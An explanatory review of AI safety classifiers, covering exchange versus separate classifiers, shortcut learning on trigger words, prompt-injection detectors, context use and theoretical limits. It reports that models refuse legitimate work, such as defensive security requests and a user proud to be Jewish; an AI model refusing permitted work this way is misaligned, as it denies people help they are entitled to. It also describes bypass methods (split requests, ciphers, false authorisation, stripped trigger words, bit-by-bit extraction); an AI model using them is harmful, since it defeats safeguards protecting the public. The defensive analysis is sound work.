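Cunningham and colleagues made the new classifier without any new training, by letting their input classifier keep reading after the reply had started. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because the instructions Sharma and colleagues had published for an input classifier already covered both the user's and the assistant's turns.

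An exchange classifier should help with disguised replies because it also sees the prompt, which gives the reply's words their meaning. Its advantage against split requests is less obvious, because the input classifier also sees all the pieces. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable once the guarded model starts to reply. The model reassembles the pieces, and the result often resembles the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

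Seeing both the prompt and the reply doesn't guarantee a better verdict. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tested very simple classifiers that compare numerical summaries of texts. When safe and unsafe replies answered the same prompts, one classifier scored 0.670 on the reply alone and 0.615 on the prompt and reply together, where 0.5 is chance. The shared prompt probably diluted the summary. These classifiers can't interpret a reply in light of its prompt. A language model can, but a developer should still test whether it does.

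### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid red teamers to attack both and try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

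| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| What reads the reply | A small internal model, without the prompt | A model based on Claude Haiku 3.5, with the prompt |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 10 to 32 | 1.1 to 32 |
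| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

Anthropic says this cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. That is true of the observed rates, but the counts are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

The intervals in the table are based on a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. A count of 13 vulnerabilities is plausible if the system's true average is between about 7 and 22, and a count of 2 is plausible if it is between 0.24 and 7.2. Dividing these ranges by the number of queries gives the intervals for the rates, which overlap almost completely.

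Comparing the two rates directly is fairer than checking whether their intervals overlap. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries, so if the two designs were equally robust, it would have 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about 25% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the rates runs from 0.5 to 19, so compared with the exchange classifier, the separate classifiers could be anywhere from half as vulnerable to 19 times as vulnerable.

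Even these figures rest on assumptions that are too strong. Vulnerabilities aren't really independent, because a red teamer with one good idea may submit several versions of it. The effort behind each query also varies. One person might think for an hour before sending a query, while another sends hundreds of small variations.

The attacks that worked on all eight questions matter most for Anthropic's purposes, and their rates differ even less, at 5.8 against 4.4 per million queries. These attacks took longer to find with the exchange classifier, 100 hours compared with an average of 27, but the 100 hours come from a single attack, and the red teamers reported the times themselves.

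The guarded models also differed, which further complicates the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because Sharma and colleagues' work suggests that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The earlier table partly supports them, since safety training alone stopped few attacks. But that test used versions of one model, while Opus 4 is more capable than Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 may be better at following a complicated disguise, which would make the exchange classifier look worse than it is, or better at refusing, which would make the classifier look better than it is.

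A more serious problem is that the new design adds the prompt and also uses a larger model to judge the reply. The larger model accounts for the 50% increase in computation. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust, so some of the improvement could come from size alone. A fairer test would have given the old design an equally large output classifier.

Blocking more does not explain why the exchange classifier caught more. Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. In the first week on real traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, compared with 0.073% for the separate classifiers.

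A later system, which chains two exchange classifiers to save money, adds a little evidence. Red teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. Together, the two systems had seven in 795,000 queries. If their true rate were the same as that of the separate classifiers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. However, by the time of the later test, Anthropic had changed the rewards and half the questions, and had moved to newer classifier models.

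An exchange classifier is probably the better design, and the best reason to think so is that some replies can't be understood without their prompts. The red-teaming results are consistent with that argument but add little to it, and they don't establish that the improvement is twofold. If the true rates were the ones observed, Anthropic would need roughly two million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

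## Do classifiers respond to wording or to meaning?

A classifier that reads the prompt and the reply together can still misjudge them if it has learned to rely on surface cues. A surface cue is a word, format or topic that often appears in harmful requests but doesn't make a request harmful. Suppose the nurse asks the hospital's assistant, "Could this much potassium kill him?" A classifier that reacts to the word "kill" will flag the question, which is a false positive. The same classifier may miss a harmful request written in calm, technical language because it contains none of the cues. Both errors come from relying on surface cues, and moving the classifier's threshold can't fix that.

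### How words come to stand for harm

Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters until its verdicts match the labels on the training examples, regardless of how it reaches those verdicts. If a word appears in many harmful examples and few harmless ones, reacting to the word is an easy way to match the labels. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual training target encourages this, because the classifier only has to produce a one-word verdict and doesn't have to account for the rest of the text.

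Developers often have language models write the training examples, and these tend to follow a few patterns. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that in the training data for WildGuard, an open classifier with 7 billion parameters, harmless prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. They measured how strongly each word w goes with a label y using a statistic called local mutual information:

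LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together, p(y | w) is the share of the word's appearances that have the label, and p(y) is the label's share overall. In an invented example, half of all training prompts are harmful. "Poison" appears in 1% of prompts, and 95% of those are harmful, so it scores 0.0095 × log 1.9, or about 0.006. "Write" appears in 20% of prompts, and 70% of those are harmful, so it scores 0.14 × log 1.4, or about 0.047. An ordinary word with a weaker link to harm can therefore score higher than an alarming one because it is more common.

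To test whether classifiers use such words, Tasawong and colleagues gave them meaningless jumbles of the words most associated with the harmful label. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally rejected more of these jumbles as they got longer, which didn't happen with jumbles of random words. The researchers also added words associated with the harmless label to 683 harmful prompts. This raised the number of missed prompts to 135 for NemoGuard but only 20 for WildGuard, so classifiers differ a good deal in how much they depend on these words.

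Replies contain surface cues too. In WildGuard's training data, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them are labeled harmless. Each label may well be correct, but the data includes no reply that contains both a refusal and harmful help. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added refusal wording to harmful replies and tested nine classifiers. Seven of them changed their verdict from harmful to harmless on an average of 16% of the harmful replies when given at least one of three phrases. The other two, trained on a more varied set of safe replies, changed their verdict on only about 5%, not much more than when the researchers added unrelated sentences.

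### Tests for false alarms

XSTest and OR-Bench, the prompt sets behind the Mozilla.ai error rates given earlier, test for false positives of this kind. XSTest matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. A safe prompt might use "kill" to mean ending a computer process. OR-Bench includes harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

Two related classifiers do well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents one that writes a short argument that the prompt is harmless, then an argument that it is harmful, and then chooses between them. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts. Its successor, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), doesn't write out the arguments and wrongly flagged 4.0%. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 2.8%, but Tasawong and colleagues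 found that it missed 23% of the harmful prompts.

A classifier may also score well on XSTest partly because the wording is familiar. When WildGuard flagged a prompt as harmful, it was right 98.4% of the time on XSTest but only 39.9% of the time on OR-Bench. The harmless prompts in XSTest have about the same mix of harmless-sounding and harmful-sounding words as WildGuard's training data, while those in OR-Bench contain twice as many harmful-sounding words as harmless-sounding ones. Part of the gap may come from the share of harmful prompts in each set, but a developer who had tested WildGuard only on XSTest would have greatly overestimated how reliable its flags were.

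Some false positives reflect problems with the test's labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier flagged harmless prompts for figurative uses of "punish" and "burn it down", but also that a notable portion of its apparent errors came from debatable labels. The balance between false positives and false negatives varies a lot from one classifier to another. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 classifiers, Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 had much higher false positive rates than false negative rates.

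When AI models themselves decide what to refuse, refusing more harmless prompts doesn't necessarily mean complying with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (−0.03). On OR-Bench, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. The rates for Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.8% and 0.16%. The name of a group can also prompt a refusal. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish.

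Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests can be too easy for the same reason. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) removed trigger words from two standard sets of harmful requests while keeping their intent. This raised the average attack success rate across ten models from 3.86% to 87.54% on one set and from 10.55% to 79.10% on the other.

### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

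A prompt injection is text, often hidden in a web page or document, meant to give an AI model instructions its user didn't intend. Classifiers built to detect prompt injections are especially likely to rely on surface cues, because many attacks use stock phrases that also occur in ordinary writing.

Plain keyword matching, which ignores meaning, can produce mostly false positives. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of posts on the code-sharing site GitHub for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After filtering, 123 candidates remained, and 116 were false positives. In 53 cases the phrase happened to appear in ordinary English, such as "new instructions", and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks.

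In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) tested trained detectors on NotInject, a set they built of 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in injections, such as "ignore". To choose the words, they ranked vocabulary by frequency in attacks and in ordinary prompts, picked words with large differences in rank, and had people check the list. The sentences are divided equally into those with one, two and three trigger words. The table compares the results with the share of real attacks that each system caught.

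| System | Harmless NotInject sentences passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard flagged nearly everything that contained a trigger word. Llama Guard 3, which was trained to catch harmful content, flagged almost nothing, but it also missed most of the injections.

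To make InjecGuard, Li and Liu trained an ordinary detector and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged was a surface cue. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from these tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences that it passed rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks that it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%.

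Two years later, the same detector did badly on a different kind of harmless text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the results that tools return to AI agents. PIGuard, which gives the same scores as InjecGuard, flagged 29.5% of the harmless results in one set, enough to interrupt about 60% of the tasks. It gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message saying only that a password had been updated. The extra training had dealt with the trigger words, but the detector had been trained on few tool results.

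Newer detectors show that this can be fixed. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged at most 0.6% of the same harmless results. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on the kind of text agents read, flagged none of them. It caught 82% of the attacks when its threshold was set to allow 1% false positives. But detectors' rankings changed greatly between tests. At the same false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95% of attacks in a test that shared material with its training data and 2% in one that didn't. Liu concludes that benchmark scores mostly reflect how closely the test resembles a detector's training data, so teams choosing a detector should test it on their own traffic.

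General content classifiers now do fairly well on NotInject, though trigger words still have some effect. Lek and colleagues report that IBM's Granite Guardian wrongly flags 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rises from 0% to 3.5%, and WildGuard's from 0.9% to 2.7%.

### Refusals at a cyber-defence competition

Security work is hard for any safeguard that reacts to wording, because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research lab of the data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition defend live systems against professional attackers, and all the requests studied were legitimate. The study measured refusals by three AI models from 2024, not by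 separate classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about today's classifiers.

The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most useful defensive work: 43.8% for system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis and 22.7% for vulnerability assessment. The models refused no requests for log analysis, which rarely involves attack vocabulary.

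Requests containing at least one of eleven attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The study describes the other requests as semantically equivalent, but the students wrote each request for whatever task was at hand, so some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the words.

These percentages also imply that only about 120 of the requests contained an attack word, and that around 250 of the 291 refusals were for requests without one. A statistical model given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance, scoring 0.572 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used embeddings, numerical summaries of the whole text, scored 0.827. The AI models seem to have reacted mainly to a request's overall resemblance to harmful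 ones, which is still a surface cue but a subtler one than a list of forbidden words. The paper's results therefore support a milder conclusion than Campbell (2026) draws in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post for Scale Labs, which says that once certain words appear, deeper reasoning about intent often never happens.

Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation (for example, by stating that the user was on the defending team) and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers rewrote requests to remove such statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they rewrote only requests that the models had refused, the rate could only go down, and some of those requests would probably have succeeded on a second try without any change.

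Requests with both an attack word and a statement of authorisation were refused 50% of the time, compared with 28.7% for those with an attack word alone. Judging by the study's percentages, the 50% seems to be based on only about ten requests.

Campbell and colleagues suggest models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because people use false ones in jailbreaks. This distrust is partly reasonable, since anyone can type that they are authorised. They therefore recommend sending authorisation to the model as a signal from the system instead of as text in the prompt. The vetted exemptions that Anthropic grants some customers already work roughly this way.

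The study's overall refusal rate is probably somewhat too high, because software identified refusals by looking for stock phrases. In a sample of 200 replies, the software counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%.

### Are encoders better at this than decoders?

An encoder processes text in both directions, which should help it with ambiguous words. A decoder, the type of model behind Llama Guard and most chatbots, processes text from left to right, so it handles an alarming phrase before any later words that might explain the phrase. Lek and colleagues show this with an XSTest prompt about a fictional character's credit card details. Moving the alarming phrase within the prompt could reverse a decoder's classification.

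Jeon and colleagues compared encoders with decoders. They trained two Ettin encoders on replies from 16 AI models. Seven automated judges had labelled the replies by majority vote. Each classifier was scored with F1, which combines the share of harmful replies caught with the share of flags that are correct. The smaller encoder scored 0.547 and the larger one 0.449, against 0.385 for Llama Guard 4. Three decoders, all general language models prompted to act as judges, did better than either encoder, scoring 0.767, 0.706 and 0.615.

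The encoders' clearest advantage is speed. On the same machine, the smaller encoder processed 245 conversations a second and Llama Guard 4 processed 1.3. The smaller encoder was weakest when a user had split a request into innocent-looking parts. It missed 51% of the harmful replies in these cases, while the larger encoder missed 12% and Llama Guard 4 missed 67%.

This comparison can't show that reading in both directions helped, because Jeon and colleagues trained the encoders for this task but used Llama Guard as Meta released it. The training labels were also unreliable, since agreement among the seven judges was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Encoders can evidently still respond to surface cues, as InjecGuard, which flagged the password message, is an encoder. The training examples probably matter more than the architecture.

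### Reducing the reliance on cues

A developer can try to cancel the effect of surface cues without retraining the classifier. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the meaning but keeps the cues, then ran WildGuard on the shuffled prompt and subtracted a share of that score from the original score. At full strength, correcting for harmful-sounding words raised the share of flags that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. The cues often point to the right verdict, so ignoring them also removes some correct verdicts.

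Feng and colleagues had more success with refusal wording. In the seven more susceptible classifiers, they switched off the components most responsible for the reaction to that wording, which were at most 8.6% of those they considered. The average share of harmful replies whose verdict changed fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy on ordinary replies stayed about the same. However, this method requires knowing which cue to look for.

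Developers can address the problem earlier, in the written policies they use to generate training data. Anthropic reported large gains from its list of harmless topics and from its new biology rules for Fable 5, but neither result isolates the effect of wording. The new Fable 5 rules may also have changed which requests counted as violations. If so, part of the drop in diverted requests is not evidence of how well the classifier reads.

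Linear probes can also depend on wording. They read a model's activations instead of its text, but activations carry information about which words are present. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that when researchers removed the most predictive words, probes for malicious intent fell from a perfect 1.0 to below 0.10, where 0.5 is chance. A score that low means the probes usually ranked harmful prompts as safer than harmless ones.

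The most direct remedy is to train on pairs of examples that differ only in the property the classifier should detect. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) applied this to probes for six open models in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In the standard training data, attacks differ from harmless examples in length and in their position in the conversation. A simple formula that used only length and position scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

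Kale and Vishwanath added two harmless counterparts for many of the attacks: the same point in the conversation without the injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's format. The same type of classifier then wrongly flagged a typical 17% of injection-free conversations, down from 59%, and 11% of harmless notices, down from 95%.

In applications that weren't in the training data, false alarms stayed low, at 6% and 10%, but the probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, down from 89% without the pairs. This was partly because scores were lower overall in unfamiliar applications, so a developer who moves a probe to a new product should at least set the threshold again.

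## How much context does a correct verdict need, and can context mislead?

Even if a classifier reads every word of a question, it may need context that the question doesn't contain to judge it correctly. A nurse might ask, "How much of this sedative would kill an adult?" about a patient who has swallowed too many tablets, and a person planning a murder might ask the same thing. A service can verify some kinds of context better than others.

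| Context | Suggests allowing an answer | Suggests blocking it | Can the service verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | A hospital's assistant for staff | A homework app for children | Yes, the developer knows which product sent the request |
| Earlier conversation | Questions about treating an overdose | Threats against a relative | Partly. The service can store what the user said but can't tell whether it is true |
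| The user's role | A nurse on a ward | Unknown | Only by a check outside the conversation, such as a staff login |
| Policy in force | Staff may ask about toxic doses | No lethal doses for anyone | Yes, the developer chose it |

The rows can conflict. If the nurse has logged in to the hospital's assistant but has spent ten minutes saying how much she hates the patient in bed four, the assistant shouldn't answer. Blocking may also not be enough, since a user who has talked about suicide needs to hear about a crisis line.

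### Stated and verified context

Stated context is what users type about themselves and their purposes. Verified context is what the service has established another way, such as through a staff login or a contract with a known laboratory. If the software pastes a verified fact such as "The user is a nurse" into the conversation, the classifier can't distinguish it from a sentence the user typed. The software therefore has to put verified facts in a part of the input that users can't write to, and the developer has to train the classifier to trust only that part.

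Stated context still has some value, because most people who say they are nurses probably are. But lying is easy, so a claim is least reliable where the potential harm is greatest and a determined person has the most reason to lie. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, they triggered every platform's safeguards but still got usable attack information from each within 12 hours. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists presenting harmful requests as legitimate among their techniques. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) notes that GAO ran too few trials for statistical significance, so the tests show that people can get around the safeguards but not how often they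 would succeed.

Honest users may not gain much from stating their purpose either. In the cyber-defence competition, claims of authorisation didn't reduce refusals.

### Do classifiers use the context they get?

The right context helps only if the classifier uses it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 language models used to judge whether a prompt is safe. Ten were general models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were specialised classifiers, including Llama Guard 4.

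The first experiment used 194 English prompts containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, around when the training data for many of the judges ended. People wrote a short explanation of each unfamiliar term. These explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. The change ranged from a gain of 0.09 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS to a slight loss for Qwen3. Explanations taken from other prompts made little difference.

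Explanations gave no consistent benefit on a second set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, probably because the judges already knew most of the local terms. The judges were more likely to change their verdicts on prompts with rarer words. They seem to use context mainly to fill gaps in their knowledge.

The second experiment changed the policy. Under the original policy, neutral information about a sensitive topic is safe, while content that promotes harm is unsafe. One new version declared everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe. Another declared any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, so that even a question about where to find help with self-harm should be flagged. For a judge f and N prompts, Alloula and colleagues define steerability as the share of verdicts that change when policy s′ replaces policy s:

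steerability = (number of prompts x where f(x | s′) ≠ f(x | s)) / N

On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts (about 39 prompts) when they should have changed over 15% (more than 115). This measure also counts changes in the wrong direction, so the researchers checked accuracy too, which fell by up to 0.15. Removing the policy changed accuracy by no more than 0.02. The judges apparently applied a standard learned in training, regardless of the instructions.

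Most judges could follow an unfamiliar policy that had nothing to do with safety. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, they correctly classified every example about sports and ordinary school topics. But when the test included truly harmful content, which this policy allows, the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of it. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's specialised classifier also did poorly.

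In another version, the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", which more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed under the new policies. Part of the increase may come from the layout of the instructions, which spelled out the right category for each topic, but the words "safe" and "unsafe" probably also make judges more likely to fall back on what they learned in training.

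These results matter most to developers who adopt another developer's classifier and write their own policy into its instructions, as Llama Guard's format allows. The classifier may still apply something close to the original policy. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal this, because the two policies give the same verdict on most prompts. Developers should test the classifier on prompts where the verdicts differ and, if it fails, retrain it on examples labelled under the new policy.

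Some resistance to added context is useful, however. If one added sentence could make a classifier treat all self-harm content as safe, a user might find a way to add it. Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are also more vulnerable to false or irrelevant information.

Verified facts about the user may have little effect for a similar reason. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yeonjun In and colleagues, which found that classifiers such as Llama Guard missed many harmful requests when the right verdict depended on the user's profile. A hospital that passes the nurse's role to the classifier still has to check that the classifier uses it.

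### Different rules for different work

An employee's home address belongs in her personnel file, but posting it on social media to harass her violates her privacy. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the *POLY-GUARD* test around such differences. They collected more than 150 real policies covering eight domains and used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules. Other models, chosen for their weak safety training, then wrote examples that break each rule, and the researchers had these rewritten into harmless ones on the same topics.

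The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of the 19 classifiers they tested.

| Classifier | Online communities | EU AI Act | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.9 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 74.3 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 70.5 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
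| Azure Content Safety | 16.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

A good score in one domain evidently doesn't carry over to another. Llama Guard 4 did well on cybersecurity but caught only 3.8% of violations of rules based on the EU AI Act. It also did worse than Llama Guard 2 in four of these five domains, so a developer who upgrades a classifier can lose protection without noticing.

Microsoft's filter has categories such as violence, and insider trading probably falls outside all of them, so its score of zero on finance doesn't mean that it is broken. But a bank that put such a filter on its chatbot would be wrong to assume that it enforces the bank's rules. Language models also wrote the examples, and real violations may be less tidy.

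### Harm spread over several messages

Sometimes the missing context is the rest of the conversation. The GAO tests are a rough example. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies and found that three fell short of its current policy, yet GAO judged that ChatGPT had supplied information viable for an attack. This doesn't prove that acceptable replies added up to a dangerous plan, because the three bad replies may have contained most of the harmful detail and, according to MeriTalk, the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience.

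Reading a user's messages together can help because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose one user in 10,000 is working on a weapon, and a user sends messages of a kind three times as common in weapons work as in ordinary research. A single message raises the probability that this user is working on a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000, far too low to justify a block. If the messages were independent evidence, eight of them would multiply the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, and raise the probability to about 40%.

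Messages in a real conversation aren't independent. An honest virologist's eight questions would all be about viruses too, so each one after the first adds much less evidence than the calculation assumes. A classifier needs to look for a change in direction, such as a move from asking how a disease spreads to asking how to make it spread faster, and not just count sensitive questions.

Kang and colleagues found that classifiers were more reliable on conversations than on single requests. In the conversations they tested, the user's intent emerges gradually, so this is some evidence that a classifier benefits from reading the whole exchange. It is weaker evidence for long projects in which the user never reveals an intent.

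Such projects can also run over many sessions. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute asked for help with a grant application, and Anthropic's classifiers flagged the request. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. After Claude refused, the user hid their location and tried less restricted models.

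A company can look for such patterns by linking the sessions on an account, but an account doesn't always belong to just one person. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some requests came through a platform serving many life scientists. If the company reads that platform's history as one person's work, unrelated projects may look like a single alarming one. The company may also miss an alarming project if one person splits it across several accounts. Linking sessions also requires storing conversations for longer, which customers may not accept. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists data retention among the complaints the company set out to address with that model.

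### How much should a classifier read?

A classifier can't interpret some replies without the prompt, which is the best argument for reading more context and for the exchange classifier that Anthropic adopted. But the user wrote much of that context, which is a reason to read less of it. A classifier built on a language model has learned to follow instructions, so each passage it reads from the user is another chance to influence its verdict. When Kang and colleagues added text designed to mislead the classifiers, most were vulnerable, though they were more robust on the most severe risks.

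One argument for keeping input and output checks separate is that the user can then influence the output classifier only through what the guarded model writes.

This argument is consistent with Alloula and colleagues' finding that irrelevant context did little harm. They made that context by shuffling honest explanations between prompts, so none of it was written to change a verdict. A classifier that ignores such noise can still be swayed by text written to persuade it.

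The case for reading more context seems stronger. Developers can train a classifier to resist persuasion, but training can't make up for a prompt the classifier never receives. Developers with the budget could also keep a separate check on the reply alone to catch replies that are plainly harmful whatever the user has said about them, though this would add some false positives.

For severe harms, a service could go further and let stated context raise a score but never lower it:

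score used = max(score without the statement, score with it)

Suppose the sedative question scores 0.7 on its own and 0.3 once the user says she is a nurse. The service would keep the 0.7. If she mentions a grudge and the score rises to 0.9, it would use 0.9. The rule removes any benefit from lying about a profession, but a real nurse can't correct a false positive by explaining her job, so she needs some other way to establish who she is.

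### Verified access

A verified-access programme checks customers in advance and gives their accounts safeguards suited to their work. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Security teams can apply to a similar programme for advanced cyber capabilities on models including Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through Anthropic's trusted access programmes.

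These programmes meet a need that better classifiers can't. Even after its August update, Fable 5 sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Useful and dangerous work can involve the same steps, so even a classifier that interpreted a request perfectly couldn't infer its purpose from the text. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

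Verification doesn't establish purpose either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the users in Anthropic's biology cases included working scientists, some of whom could probably have proved their profession. Anthropic couldn't determine whether they intended harm, and Tom's Guide reports that it closed accounts because users combined sensitive research with efforts to conceal it. An application form can't reveal that kind of behaviour in advance, so the company has to keep monitoring accounts after it approves them. It can also restrict an account instead of banning it, and Leong notes that Anthropic limited some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models.

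Vetting an organisation also does not settle which of its members should have access. A university may pass because of its senior virologists' record, but a new doctoral student may then get the same permissions. An independent security researcher, by contrast, may do legitimate work but have no employer to vouch for it. If the programme accepts only organisations, that researcher faces the same safeguards as an anonymous user.

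## Can a classifier weaker than the model it guards catch everything?

Even a classifier that reads everything and has the right context will miss some harm. Computer scientists have proved several limits on what classifiers can do. Some apply to any classifier, however powerful, and others only to those that do far less computation than the model they guard, as most do.

### Judging what a text means

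*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats a classifier as a rule that sorts every possible text into permitted and forbidden. The rule can be syntactic, looking for patterns such as words on a list, or semantic, depending on what the text means. Developers usually care about the meaning. When the text is a computer program, Rice's theorem limits what a semantic rule can decide.

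Suppose a model writes a program that runs a long calculation and deletes every file on the computer if the calculation ever finishes. To decide whether the program is destructive, a classifier has to work out whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any question about a program's behaviour, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

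Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though judging programs is still hard in practice. The theorem also covers only programs, not text such as an essay about nerve agents. And it doesn't rule out a classifier with no false negatives, because a classifier can block every program it is unsure about, though this produces false positives.

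The second result does hold for texts of limited length. A coded text is as harmful as the original to anyone who can decode it, and for any harmless-looking reply, some code turns a harmful text into those words. If the user might know any code, a classifier that sees only the reply has no basis for permitting one reply and forbidding another, so it must permit everything or nothing.

This is an extreme version of the problem that led Anthropic to replace its separate output classifier. But most of these codes would be useless. A code that turned one particular cake recipe into weapon instructions would have to contain those instructions, so anyone who had it wouldn't need the model. A useful code has to work on text the user hasn't seen yet, and the user has to explain the code to the model, normally in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues say the result doesn't apply to a check that reads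 the prompt and reply together.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Reading both the prompt and the response doesn't help if every exchange is harmless on its own. A user can ask for the parts of something in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Much of its code performs functions that honest programmers also need, such as file encryption. A classifier that judged single exchanges perfectly would correctly allow requests for each of these functions.

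Even if a model could output only "yes" or "no", a user could in principle extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, as long as no input classifier blocked the questions. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 questions.

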